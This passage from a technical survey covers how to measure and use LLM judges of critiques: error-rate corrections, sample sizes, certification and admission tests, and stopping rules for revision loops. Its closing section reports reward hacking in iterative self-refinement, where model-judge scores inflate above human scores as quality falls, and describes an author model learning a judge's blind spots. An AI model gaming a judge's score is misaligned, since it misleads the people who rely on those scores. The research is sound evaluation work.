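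The method also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every kind of pair. The labelled set contained no pairs of human criticisms, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the rates apply to such pairs. Near misses, in which two reviewers criticise the same part of a paper for different reasons, were also more common in the labelled set than among the human pairs. If near misses are harder to judge, GPT-5.4 probably makes fewer false matches on ordinary pairs, and the correction subtracts too much.

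With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. A very low catch rate also leaves the true share of defects uncertain. In an illustration from *Catching One in Five* (2026), which concerns agents that handle customers' transactions, a judge catches about 20% of defects and flags 10% of cases, so the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. If such a judge flags nothing, no formula can recover the true share.

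Comparing two critics is riskier still, because the judge may find one critic's mistakes harder to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two models answered multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded the true difference.

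Fiedler gets better results from PPI++, which takes the share that human raters found in a sample of each model's own output and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the full set. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse. In the biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, though it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. A team comparing two critics should have people rate some items from each and make weaker claims if J is low for either.

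### How many human ratings are enough

The catch rate is measured only on the overreaching items in the sample, which are usually a small minority. If a judge catches 24 of 30, its measured catch rate is 0.80, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.90. If 15% of items overreach, finding 30 of them takes about 200 ratings, or 32 hours at the scientists' pace with one rater per item. The same sample contains about 170 fair items. If the judge clears 153 of them, the interval for its clearance rate is much narrower, from about 0.85 to 0.94.

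Halving the width of the interval for the catch rate takes about four times as many ratings, or 800 in this case. If only 5% of items overreach, finding even the first 30 that do takes about 600 ratings.

Rating mostly flagged items, where overreach is concentrated, quickly shows how many flags are right, but the catch rate also depends on how many overreaching items the judge missed. Suppose the team rates 100 of the stronger judge's flags and 100 of the items it passed, and finds that four of the passed items are overreaching. Among all 795 items the judge passed, there could then be anywhere from about 12 to 78 misses. The catch rate would be between 0.61 and 0.91, which is no more precise than an estimate from 200 randomly chosen items.

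### Certifying a critic with an imperfect judge

Sometimes a team needs a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a critic overreaches in fewer than 20% of its items. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this kind of question. The test assumes that the failure rate is at or above the limit and certifies the system only if the evidence against that assumption is strong. At the usual significance level, a system exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

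The test combines a small set of human ratings with a large set of the judge's verdicts. It first converts the limit into the share of items that the judge would flag if the critic were exactly at the limit. For the stronger judge and a limit of 20%, this is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 24%. The test then subtracts a safety margin:

margin = 1.645 × √[F(1 − F)/n + L²c(1 − c)/a + (1 − L)²s(1 − s)/b]

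Here *L* is the limit (0.20), *F* is the converted limit (0.24), *c* is the catch rate and *s* is the clearance rate. The judge has graded *n* items, and people have identified *a* overreaching items and *b* fair ones. The first term reflects chance variation in the judge's verdicts, and the other two reflect uncertainty about its catch rate and clearance rate.

With 1,000 judged items and the 200 human ratings from before (a = 30, b = 170), the margin is 4.5 points, so the critic passes only if the judge flags fewer than 19.5% of the items. The judge flags 20.5%, so the critic fails even though its true base rate is 15%. More verdicts from the judge would not change this, because even an unlimited number would raise the cut-off only to 20.1%.

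The 200 human ratings alone would be just enough to certify the critic, because raters found that 15% of the critiques overreached and a standard test on 200 critiques requires less than about 15.3%. The judge therefore makes the test weaker in this example. Feng and colleagues derive how good a judge has to be before its verdicts help. A judge with a catch rate of 0.90 and a clearance rate of 0.95 would flag 17.8% of the critiques against a cut-off of 18.4%, so the critic would pass by a slightly wider margin than on human ratings alone.

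Much of the difficulty comes from having to estimate the judge's error rates. If the team knew the stronger judge's rates exactly, the cut-off would be 21.8% and the critic would pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from estimating the rates the "oracle gap". They acknowledge that methods related to PPI++ detect good systems more often than their own, but prefer a test that shows how the judge's two rates affect the result.

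### Published tests for admitting a judge

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tests in two steps whether a judge can replace a human rater. The judge's scores must first correlate at 0.80 or higher with the average of three raters' scores. Then its kappa with the raters must be no more than one standard deviation below the raters' average kappa with one another. The second step removes judges that rank answers well but are always too harsh or too lenient.

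The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of raters, so it can easily be too large or too small. The task was also easier than judging a critique, because raters compared an answer with a known correct one. Their average kappa was 0.80, compared with 0.28 for Kim and colleagues' experts on correctness. When human raters agree as little as those experts did, a judge could resemble them and still be unreliable.

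*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well the judge and that rater agree with the remaining raters. The judge gets an allowance because it is cheaper than a rater, and this allowance is 0.2 when the raters are experts. The judge passes if, with the allowance, it does well enough against at least half of the raters.

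This allowance is too generous when overreach is rare. Suppose three experts rate 100 items. All three flag the same eight, and each also flags four that the other two consider fair. A judge that approves everything does at least as well as each expert on 92 items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 96. The 0.04 difference is far enough below 0.2 that this useless judge passes against all three experts. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for unbalanced labels, and a team that judges overreach should use it.

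*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that does not need the same people to rate every item. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's verdict, and measures the change in chance-corrected agreement. The judge passes if the test shows that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. In the example with three experts, a judge that approves everything fails, because replacing one rating with its verdict would lower agreement from about 0.62 to 0.28, and the test allows a drop of only about 0.04.

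| Test | Human ratings | Published results | Judge that approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Three raters; 1,994 items in the study | 36 of 54 models passed the first step and 27 passed both | Fails |
| Calderon and colleagues | At least three raters, 50 to 100 items | At least one model passed on nine of ten datasets | Can pass the basic version |
| Omar and colleagues | At least three ratings per item, often about 100 items | Models passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 47% with the best prompt for each | Fails in the example above |

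Omar and colleagues advise using their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass when agreement fell below 0.1. Agreement among Kim and colleagues' experts was 0.47 on the correctness of machine criticisms but only 0.12 on that of human criticisms, which is too low for the test. Even where the test applies, passing it means only that the judge is about as good as another rater, so a team whose raters often miss overreach may need a better judge.

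### False alarms in school software

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when real faults are very rare. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers and students, uses models as critics to look for faults in its products' answers, such as false claims or excessive praise. Over six months, these critics made 2.5 million checks and reported 140,000 failures. A second model, used much like a judge, could not confirm 94% of these failures. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one critic, the share of answers that passed its fact check fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers had not become less accurate.

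If the second model was right, about 94% of the reports overreached. Out of 1,000 reports, even the stronger judge would then pass 54 fair ones and 188 overreaching ones, so 78% of the reports that reached the analysts would still be wrong. Improving the critics was therefore the better choice.

Rohlfs and colleagues rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear or widespread faults counted, and chose a model for each critic. Most critics also had to report a failure on every one of several runs for it to count. To measure the effect, the researchers ran all 21 critics on 2,482 artificial test cases.

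| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Share of reports that were right | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The 21 critics made about 52,000 checks on these cases. After the changes, they wrongly reported a failure in fewer than one in 1,000 checks, but real failures were so rare that about half of their failure reports were still wrong. A false-alarm rate of 1% would have produced about 520 false alarms.

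The team also wrote 570 examples of severe failures to check that the quieter critics still worked. Every critic caught all of its own examples, but some had only 12. A critic that catches 12 out of 12 could still have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. For the largest set, 79 out of 79, the lower limit is 95.4%. These figures apply only to obvious failures, and the critics may miss many milder ones. Rohlfs and colleagues also tuned the critics on the same cases they used to count false alarms, and checked the reports less thoroughly before the changes than after.

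Requiring several runs to agree before flagging an item could also make a judge of critiques more cautious. If three runs of the stronger judge were independent and all had to flag an item, its clearance rate would rise from 90% to 99.9%, but its catch rate would fall from 80% to 51%. Runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so both changes would be smaller in practice.

### Audits with planted errors and clean copies

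Planting errors in real work provides known faults without requiring human raters to find them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had models insert 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included wrong numbers, broken equations and misreported sources. Twelve reviewing systems, including one the researchers built, reviewed both altered and clean copies. All but one reviewed papers from both fields.

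Detection rates varied widely. Two small models trained on conference reviews found less than 3% of the errors, while the best system found 70.6% in astrophysics and another found 81.1% in machine learning. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

On the clean copies, fewer than 10% of the faults reported by most systems were clearly false. But the main systems' mathematical criticisms were false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general issues. A single average could hide this difference, so a team should measure its judge separately on each kind of criticism.

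The false-positive rate can also rise while the number of false alarms falls. On the machine-learning papers, a longer prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false alarms from 12 to 9 and its total criticisms from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%. As far as false alarms go, an author who has to deal with every criticism would still be better off with the longer prompt.

These rates probably understate overreach. A "clean" copy has no planted errors but may contain others, so each reported fault still has to be judged real or not. Models and automatic checks made those decisions, after another model had set aside low-confidence points. Zubeldia and colleagues checked the mathematical criticisms with a component of their own reviewing system, which may have favoured that system or rejected valid criticisms it could not verify. A human rater checked the results for only one paper, and only for planted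 errors.

The same design can test a judge of critiques. When a critic correctly reports a planted error, we know the criticism is fair, so a judge that flags it is wrong. This measures the clearance rate with little effort. Deliberately false criticisms, as in the test for agreeableness, can measure the catch rate.

### Which mistakes cost more

The acceptable error rates depend on what happens to a criticism after the judge's verdict.

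| Use of the judge | Costlier mistake | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| An author reads the criticisms and can ignore bad ones | Dismissing a fair item, because the author never sees it | Is the clearance rate high? Could the judge mark items instead of deleting them? |
| A missed fault could do serious harm, as in security software | Dismissing a fair item | Does a person review every flagged item that alleges a serious fault? |
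| An author model acts on every item it receives | Passing an overreaching item, because the model may damage sound work | Is the catch rate high on this critic's own mistakes? |
| A few experts review whatever the judge passes | Passing overreaching items, because they crowd out real faults | What share of the passed items is fair at the current base rate? |
| The verdicts serve as a reward for training the critic | Passing a kind of overreach that the critic can learn to repeat | Do people rate new items as the critic changes? |
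| A team compares critics or estimates a base rate | Misjudging one critic's items more often than another's | Are there human ratings for each critic? Is J high enough for both? |

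## Rules for stopping a loop of criticism and revision

If an author model acts on every criticism the judge approves, it also acts on those the judge approved by mistake. The stopping rule determines how many rounds of revision the work goes through. The table describes six stopping rules.

| Rule | Steps | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | Criticise and revise *N* times, then return the last version | All texts need about the same amount of work |
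| The text stops changing | Compare each version with the previous one, and stop when the difference stays below a limit for *k* rounds | A text that has stopped changing is finished |
| The score stops rising | Score each version, stop when the score no longer rises, and return the best version | The judge ranks the versions correctly, even if its scores are too high or too low |
| A revision loses to its predecessor | Compare the new version with the old one, keep the winner, and stop when the old one wins | The judge can recognise small improvements |
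| No fair criticism is left | Have the judge grade every item, and stop when it flags all of them | The judge catches almost all overreach, and the critic finds the faults that matter |
| Several clean checks in a row | Run the critic on one version *k* times, and stop if no run finds a serious fault; otherwise revise and start again | Separate runs make different mistakes |

Every rule after the first also needs a cap on the number of rounds, because its condition may never be met.

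Sometimes a program can decide when to stop the loop, instead of a judge model. *WinSyn* (2026) describes a pipeline that builds tests for companies' question-answering systems. A model criticises each draft against a rubric, but the loop ends only when a fixed program accepts the draft or the stage reaches its cap. This works for structured material that a program can check, but not for an essay.

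### Rules that need no judge

The simplest alternative to a fixed number of rounds is to let the author model decide when to stop. In *RefineBench* (2025), most models that could make this choice stopped after three or four turns, although even the best model's pass rate after five turns was below 32%. *Autoreason* (SHL0MS and Hermes Agent, 2026) reports the opposite problem, that models almost never decline to change a text, even when it is already good. The two findings are compatible because a model may stop too early when it is free to stop but will find something to change when told to revise. *Autoreason* therefore includes the unchanged text among the three candidates in every round.

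A loop can also stop when the text changes little between drafts. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, converted each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two drafts was 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it was 0 if they pointed in the same direction. The loop stopped after two consecutive distances below 0.06 and ran for at most six rounds.

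One question in the study was whether cypress and Ajuga are both genera. The first draft of the answer had 16 words and the second had 82, and the distance between them was 0.144. The distance between consecutive drafts then fell to 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped at the fourth draft. That draft had 162 words and the same quality score as the second, 0.62.

Shrivastava generated six drafts for each of 60 test questions and applied every rule to the same drafts. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote, criticised and scored them. The table compares each rule with running all six rounds, which gave an average quality score of 0.670.

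| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens used | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the first draft | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Stop after three rounds | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stop when the text stops changing | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6 | 0% | 0 |
| Combine these signals with a quality score every round | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Pick the highest-scoring round afterwards | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

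Stopping based on how much the text had changed saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but stopping after three rounds saved more, and returning the first draft saved the most. Scoring every draft made the loop shorter but more than doubled its token use. Waiting for the critic's approval never ended a loop before the maximum number of rounds.

Shrivastava concludes from the last row that a much better round often exists and that no practical rule finds it. But part of the 0.115 gain is probably due to chance, because the highest of six noisy scores tends to be too high. The questions also had short answers that a single draft could often provide, so the results are weak evidence about longer work.

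A text may also stop changing while something is still wrong with it. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) points out that two similar drafts can leave out the same thing. Its method therefore drops the similarity test, tells the critic to find exactly three flaws, and revises once. This prevents an empty critique, but a critic that must find three flaws can never report that a text has none. Its output therefore can't be used to decide when to stop unless a judge filters it.

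### Stopping when the score peaks

Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, tested whether model judges can tell when revision starts to do harm. Claude Sonnet 4 received a statistical analysis of rice yields on a farm in Fukushima, Japan, and wrote advice for farmers. It then revised the advice ten times, running new analyses of the farm's data before each revision. Twelve crop scientists and 14 models scored each of the 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria. They saw the versions in random order, without knowing which round each came from.

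| Version | Crop scientists' average | Model judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 3.68 | 4.78 |
| Best version | 4.91 (round 3) | 6.21 (round 4) |
| Round 10 | 2.64 | 5.18 |

The early revisions made the advice more specific. For example, the first draft recommended shallow flooding in hot periods, while the third revision gave water depths in centimetres and temperatures at which to act. Later versions were longer and more abstract. They also included more about costs, which raised their scores for that criterion, although the data contained no economic information.

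The model judges scored 1.4 to 2.3 points too high, depending on the criterion, but the stopping rule depends only on how they rank the versions. As a group, they put the peak in quality within one round of where the experts put it, on all seven criteria and on the overall average. But they rated the last version above the first draft, so a team that compared only those two would have concluded that ten rounds had helped.

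Individual judges varied much more. Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best, found the peak within one round in seven of the eight series of scores. Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, was the worst and did so in only one. This fits the evidence that models judge their own work too leniently, though eight related series are too few to prove it.

A rule that always stopped at round 3 would have matched the best result, 87.5%, because the experts' scores peaked between rounds 2 and 4 in seven of the eight series, counting ties. Nobody could have known beforehand to choose round 3, though, and that choice is based on a single sequence of 11 texts. The study supports the claim that revision can go on too long more strongly than the claim that a judge finds the right round more reliably than a small fixed cap.

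Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend having experts score one pilot run and keeping only the judge models whose scores peak where the experts' scores do. They also recommend using several judges, excluding models from the author model's family, and stopping when the highest score so far no longer rises. Experts then need to check only the selected version. The researchers describe this as guidance from one case study, not a validated algorithm. The loop has to run past the peak to detect it, so it must save every version and return the best one instead of the last.

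Some systems require two signals before they stop. The loop in *AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which revises proposals to use telescopes, stops when the new draft's cosine similarity to the old one is above 0.90 and the reviewer's score has improved by less than one point. Otherwise, it stops after three rounds. It checks similarity because the author model sometimes makes only superficial edits, and it checks the score because a reviewer's score may stay the same by chance.

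The loop's own measures of progress moved in opposite directions. After the first revision, the share of proposals that the reviewing model accepted rose from about 33% to 99%, but the average score fell by 0.99 points. The second revision raised acceptance by only 0.75 percentage points and lowered the score by another 0.09 points. A rule that kept the highest-scoring version would usually have returned the first draft, while a rule based on acceptance would have returned a revision.

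The rise in acceptance to 99%, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a real improvement, does not establish that the abstracts got better, because their reviewer also accepts many bad ones. They tested it on real proposal abstracts that they had damaged by deleting and shuffling sentences and replacing details with vague phrases. The full reviewing system rejected only 46.7% of these. The single reviewer, which they used in the loop, rejected 58.5% and so accepted about four in ten.

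### Stopping when a revision loses to its predecessor

A loop can stop when a revision is judged no better than the version before it, which avoids the need for a reliable score. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to improve answers for training other models. A model criticised and revised an answer, then judged whether the new version was better. The loop continued from the new version if it was, and otherwise kept the old one and stopped. It was capped at ten rounds and ran for an average of 3.4 in one experiment.

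The researchers also repeated each comparison ten times with the two answers in random order. The judge always preferred the first revision to the original answer. Its agreement with its earlier choices fell to about 80% within the first four revisions, and to nearly 50% when it compared the final version with the revision it had rejected, so the decision to stop was close to random.

If the last few versions are equally good, a judge that chooses between them at random does little harm, because it accepts one further revision on average before it stops. The risk of stopping too soon is greater earlier on, when revisions still help. If the judge recognises each real improvement 80% of the time, the chance that it accepts four in a row is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Asking the judge several times, with the two versions presented in both orders, would make an early stop less likely.

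GPT-4 preferred the answers from the loop with a judge to those from a loop without one in up to 72.5% of comparisons, and the advantage grew with the number of rounds. With a judge, the fifth revision beat the second 81% of the time, versus 33% without one. Part of that difference comes from selection, because only answers that kept winning reached a fifth revision. Cayir and colleagues also used models for nearly all of their comparisons, so biases shared by the models may have inflated the results.

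A loop can also keep the best version so far and continue after a failure. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) uses this approach to translate statements from ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can check. The share of translations that passed the automatic prover never fell from one step to the next, and on ProofNet, one of four test collections, it barely rose after the fourth step.

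Passing the prover does not guarantee that a translation has kept the original meaning, so a model judged that separately. On ProofNet, this judge agreed with human annotation 88.7% of the time but misjudged 72.1% of the rarer kind of case (its false-negative rate). A loop that keeps the best-rated version can therefore keep a bad one when the judge is wrong.

### Stopping when no fair criticism is left

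The rules so far judge whole texts. A judge of overreach grades single criticisms, and the natural rule for it is to stop when it flags everything the critic raises. Suppose a text is finished but the critic still raises *n* unfounded items each round. If the judge catches each one with probability *c*, the loop ends in a given round with probability

*c* × *c* × … × *c* = *cⁿ*

| Catch rate | Ends in a given round, five items | Ends within ten rounds, five items | Ends in a given round, two items |
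|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | more than 0.99 | 0.90 |

With a catch rate of 0.80, the loop takes about three rounds on average to end, and the author model receives about three unfounded criticisms in that time. With a catch rate of 0.25, it would take 1,024 rounds on average, so in practice only the cap ends the loop. A cap of ten rounds would let through about 37 unfounded criticisms of a text that needed no changes. Most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested on comments about student programs had catch rates below 0.25.

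The last column shows that a critic that raises fewer unfounded items also helps end the loop, as does a better judge. If the critic raises two unfounded items instead of five, a judge with a catch rate of 0.80 is about twice as likely to end the loop in any round.

These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent between items and between rounds, which they often won't be. If the judge either rejects all five unfounded items or accepts all five, the chance of stopping in a given round rises from 0.33 to 0.80. If instead the critic raises the same five items every round and the judge always gives the same verdicts, the loop has a 33% chance of ending in the first round and otherwise never ends. A simple safeguard is to send a criticism to a person if the critic repeats it after the author model has responded.

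The calculation also assumes that a finished text stays finished. But any unfounded criticism that gets through may lead the author model to introduce a real fault, which the critic can then report.

The judge can also end the loop too soon by dismissing a fair criticism. Suppose the critic reports the text's one serious fault, and the judge has a clearance rate of 0.90. If the critic raises nothing else, the loop has a 10% chance of stopping with the fault still there. If the critic also raises five unfounded items, the loop stops only if the judge flags all six, and the chance of that is 0.10 × 0.33, or about 3%. The unfounded items make an early stop less likely only because they make any stop less likely.

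The stopping rule should require only that no serious fair item is left, and the author model can deal with the minor ones in a final pass. In the Aunt Dahlia example, the remark that "clearly" is a little strong is fair but minor, and a critic can nearly always find another like it. If every fair item keeps the loop running, it may never end, even with a perfect judge.

### Five clean checks in a row

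In Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline, acceptance depends on repeated checks. The verifier divides faults into critical errors, which break the proof's logic, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument for it is incomplete. One bug report can cover the whole proof because the verifier continues after either kind of fault. After a critical error, it skips the steps that depend on the error but still checks independent parts of the proof. After a gap, it assumes that the step is true.

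The model reviews and improves its own proof before the first check. The pipeline then repeats a cycle of bug reports and corrections until it accepts or rejects the proof. It accepts a proof that passes five checks with no failures and rejects one in which critical errors or major gaps keep appearing. After a rejection, the procedure can start again with a new proof.

The optional review of each bug report checks whether the criticism goes too far. Huang and Yang found that the verifier seldom missed critical errors but sometimes reported gaps that mathematicians would not consider gaps. Even when it wrongly called an error critical, the passage almost always needed some revision.

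The table shows how the number of checks affects three kinds of proof, assuming the checks are independent. The error rates are illustrative, since Huang and Yang did not measure how often their verifier errs.

| Clean checks required | Flawed proof passes, if each check misses the flaw 30% of the time | Sound proof passes, if each check wrongly faults it 10% of the time | Proof passes with a flaw the critic can never see |
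|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.00007 | 0.43 | 1 |

Five checks reduce the chance that an ordinary flaw goes undetected to about one in 400, but they also reject 41% of sound proofs. In this pipeline, those rejections mostly cause delay, because a failed proof goes back for correction and the author model can respond to a mistaken report by explaining the step more clearly. A pipeline that discarded every proof after one failure would lose many sound ones.

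The review could shift this balance if it also screened the reports from the five checks, with a catch rate of 0.80 and a clearance rate of 0.90. It would delete most false reports, so each check would wrongly fault a sound proof 2% of the time instead of 10%, and the proof would pass all five with probability 0.90 instead of 0.59. But it would also delete a tenth of the correct reports. The chance that a check misses the flaw would rise from 30% to 37%, and the chance that a flawed proof passes all five from 0.0024 to 0.0069. For most purposes, passing more sound proofs would justify this small added risk.

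The last column of the table shows the main weakness of repeated checks. A critic that misses 30% of flaws on average might have a 30% chance of missing any given flaw on each check, or it might always miss only the same 30% of flaws. One check lets through 30% of flawed proofs in either case, but five checks let through 0.24% in the first case and still 30% in the second. Real critics are probably somewhere in between. In NVIDIA's olympiad system, one proof passed all 24 judgments even though a counterexample refuted it.

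Huang and Yang ran two of their three models at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model's answers vary little between runs. Their five checks may therefore have been less independent than five checks by different models or with different instructions.

The pipeline still performed well outside the olympiad. MathArena, an independent evaluator, tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 mathematics competition for university students. The pipeline scored 94.5% and placed third among 434 human participants, while the same model without it scored 57.7% and placed 92nd.

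### Weighing what a revision could fix against what it could break

None of these rules considers how likely the next revision is to do harm. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive a rule that does. Let *b* be the probability that the current version is right, *α* the chance that a revision fixes a wrong version, and *β* the chance that it breaks a right one. The expected gain from one more revision is

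(1 − *b*)*α* − *bβ*

This is positive only if *b*, the estimated probability that the current version is right, is below *α* / (*α* + *β*), so the loop should stop once *b* reaches that value. To estimate *b*, the method starts with the share of first drafts that are right, runs the verifier eight times on each version, and updates the estimate using the verifier's two error rates.

The researchers tested the rule on school mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. In one version, the loop ran normally. In the other, they changed numbers or conditions in the copy of the problem that the model used for its revisions, so that revising would often make the answer worse.

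| | Normal loop | Sabotaged loop |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a revision fixes a wrong answer (*α*) | 42.3% | 32.0% |
| Chance that it breaks a right answer (*β*) | 2.0% | 78.6% |
| Confidence at which to stop | 95.4% | 28.9% |
| Right answers with no revision | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Right answers after five revisions | 87.5% | 11.6% |
| Right answers with the stopping rule | 84.5% | 72.2% |

The same votes can justify stopping in one loop but not in the other. With the measured error rates, six favourable votes out of eight for a first draft in the normal loop give a confidence of about 92%, which is too low to stop. In the sabotaged loop, five favourable votes give about 75%, which is more than enough. A single confidence threshold would therefore be wrong for one of the loops.

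The rule protected the sabotaged loop from collapse, but so did much simpler rules. Stopping once more than half the votes were favourable gave 69.0% correct answers, and the rule's advantage over no revision was small enough that it could be due to chance. In the normal loop, five revisions did better than the rule. The rule is mainly useful as a safeguard when a team doesn't know whether revision helps, but the team then needs up to 300 labelled pairs of versions, from before and after a revision, to estimate *α* and *β*.

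The method treats the eight votes as independent, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated votes on one answer may be correlated. It also fails when the verifier can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In a sabotaged loop with Llama 3 8B, whose Youden's J was 0.03, the rule allowed revision to continue, and the share of right answers fell from 80.3% to 22.3%. A more cautious rule, which replaced the current version only if a new one got at least five more votes out of eight, kept the share at 79.3%.

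For an essay, a team could estimate the same two chances by having people read a sample of revisions and count how many removed a serious fault and how many introduced one. Wang and colleagues noticed in their telescope loop that when a reviewer did not quote the passage at fault, the author model often edited unrelated sections and sometimes changed correct text. Requiring every criticism to quote the passage it faults should therefore lower *β*.

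### When experts would stop

Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, asked finance professionals when a text needed no more work. In an earlier survey, experts had chosen the best of three model-written answers to questions about companies. A model then revised the winning answers in two ways, using either the experts' written criticisms or only their votes. For 50 questions, one hundred other professionals compared the original with both revisions without knowing which was which.

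The raters gave the originals an average of 6.87 out of 10, the revisions based on criticisms 7.33 and those based on votes 7.29. When they preferred the revision based on criticisms, 52% said it needed no more work, compared with 42% when they preferred the original and 41% when they preferred the revision based on votes. The differences between these percentages were not statistically significant.

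About half of the professionals still wanted changes to the version they liked best, so a rule that continues the loop until no reviewer has a suggestion is too strict. If three reviewers each independently had a 52% chance of being satisfied, all three would be satisfied only 14% of the time.

For 18 of the 50 questions, the original answer had a higher average rating than any of its revisions. The weakest originals gained up to four points from revision, while those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Ling and colleagues explain that unnecessary restructuring made strong answers less specific, and they suggest revising only when the estimated quality is below a practical threshold.

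The loss is probably smaller than it looks. Each answer had only about ten ratings, so some originals scored 9 or 10 partly by luck, and any new version would tend to score lower. Some of the weakest originals were also unlucky and would have seemed to improve anyway. A fairer test would use one group's ratings to sort the originals and another group's to measure the change.

A team could combine these rules in one loop, which it would have to test on its own work:

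1. Have the critic review the first draft and the judge grade each item. If no serious item is fair, return the draft unchanged.
2. Otherwise, send the author model only the serious, fair items, each with the passage it concerns.
3. Compare the new version with the old one in both orders, and keep the old one unless the new one wins both times.
4. Check the version that was kept. Stop when several checks in a row, preferably by different models, find no serious fair item.
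5. Stop after three or four rounds in any case, and give a person the best version along with any serious criticisms that remain.

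## What goes wrong once the judge controls the loop

A judge can do well on a fair sample of criticisms and still do badly when it runs a loop. The test sample contains ordinary criticisms, while the loop keeps the drafts the judge rates highest. Those include drafts it has overrated, so its mistakes are more common in the loop's results than in the test.

### Choosing the highest score

Suppose an author model writes drafts whose real quality averages 6 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge's scores are right on average, but each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The loop returns the draft with the highest score.

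| Drafts to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 6.6 |

The errors cancel out across all the drafts but not among the winners, because an error in a draft's favor helps it win. Differences in quality account for only a fifth of the variance in the scores (0.25 / 1.25), so only a fifth of the winner's lead comes from higher quality.

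Random errors exaggerate the gain without making the result worse, but a blind spot can make it worse. Suppose a second judge scores every draft correctly, except that it gives a 10 to any draft with a certain kind of confident false claim. One draft in 50 contains such a claim and deserves a 3, and all the others deserve a 6. On randomly chosen drafts, this judge is right 98% of the time. But if it picks the highest-scoring of 10 drafts, there is an 18% chance that a bad one wins. With 100 drafts the chance is 87%, and the average quality of the winner falls to 3.4. An author model that reads the judge's comments may produce a bad draft that wins sooner, since it can learn what the judge rewards.

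A judge that only grades criticisms also selects the final draft, because its verdicts determine when the loop stops. Suppose the critic keeps reporting a serious fault that the author model can't fix, and the judge upholds the criticism 90% of the time. If its verdicts are independent, there is a 65% chance that it dismisses the criticism and stops the loop within ten rounds. A test would find the judge 90% accurate on this criticism, but the loop stops only when the judge wrongly dismisses it.

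### Revising against a model's score

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Researchers first studied it in training. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that when training optimizes a learned score hard enough, true quality usually rises to a peak and then falls.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found something similar without any training. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, judged and revised 23 college-application essays, five times each. People with a background in the humanities scored the versions in shuffled order with the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising on only one of the four criteria, grammar and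 punctuation. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human scores for its essays were rising by the end.

A separate copy of GPT-3.5 was given one essay at a time and none of the earlier exchange, and its scores stayed close to the human scores. The earlier exchange therefore seems to have distorted the judge's scores more than the essays did. The gap between the judge's and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when author and judge were given different numbers of earlier rounds. Showing the judge only the current version is an easy precaution, although this evidence comes from old models.

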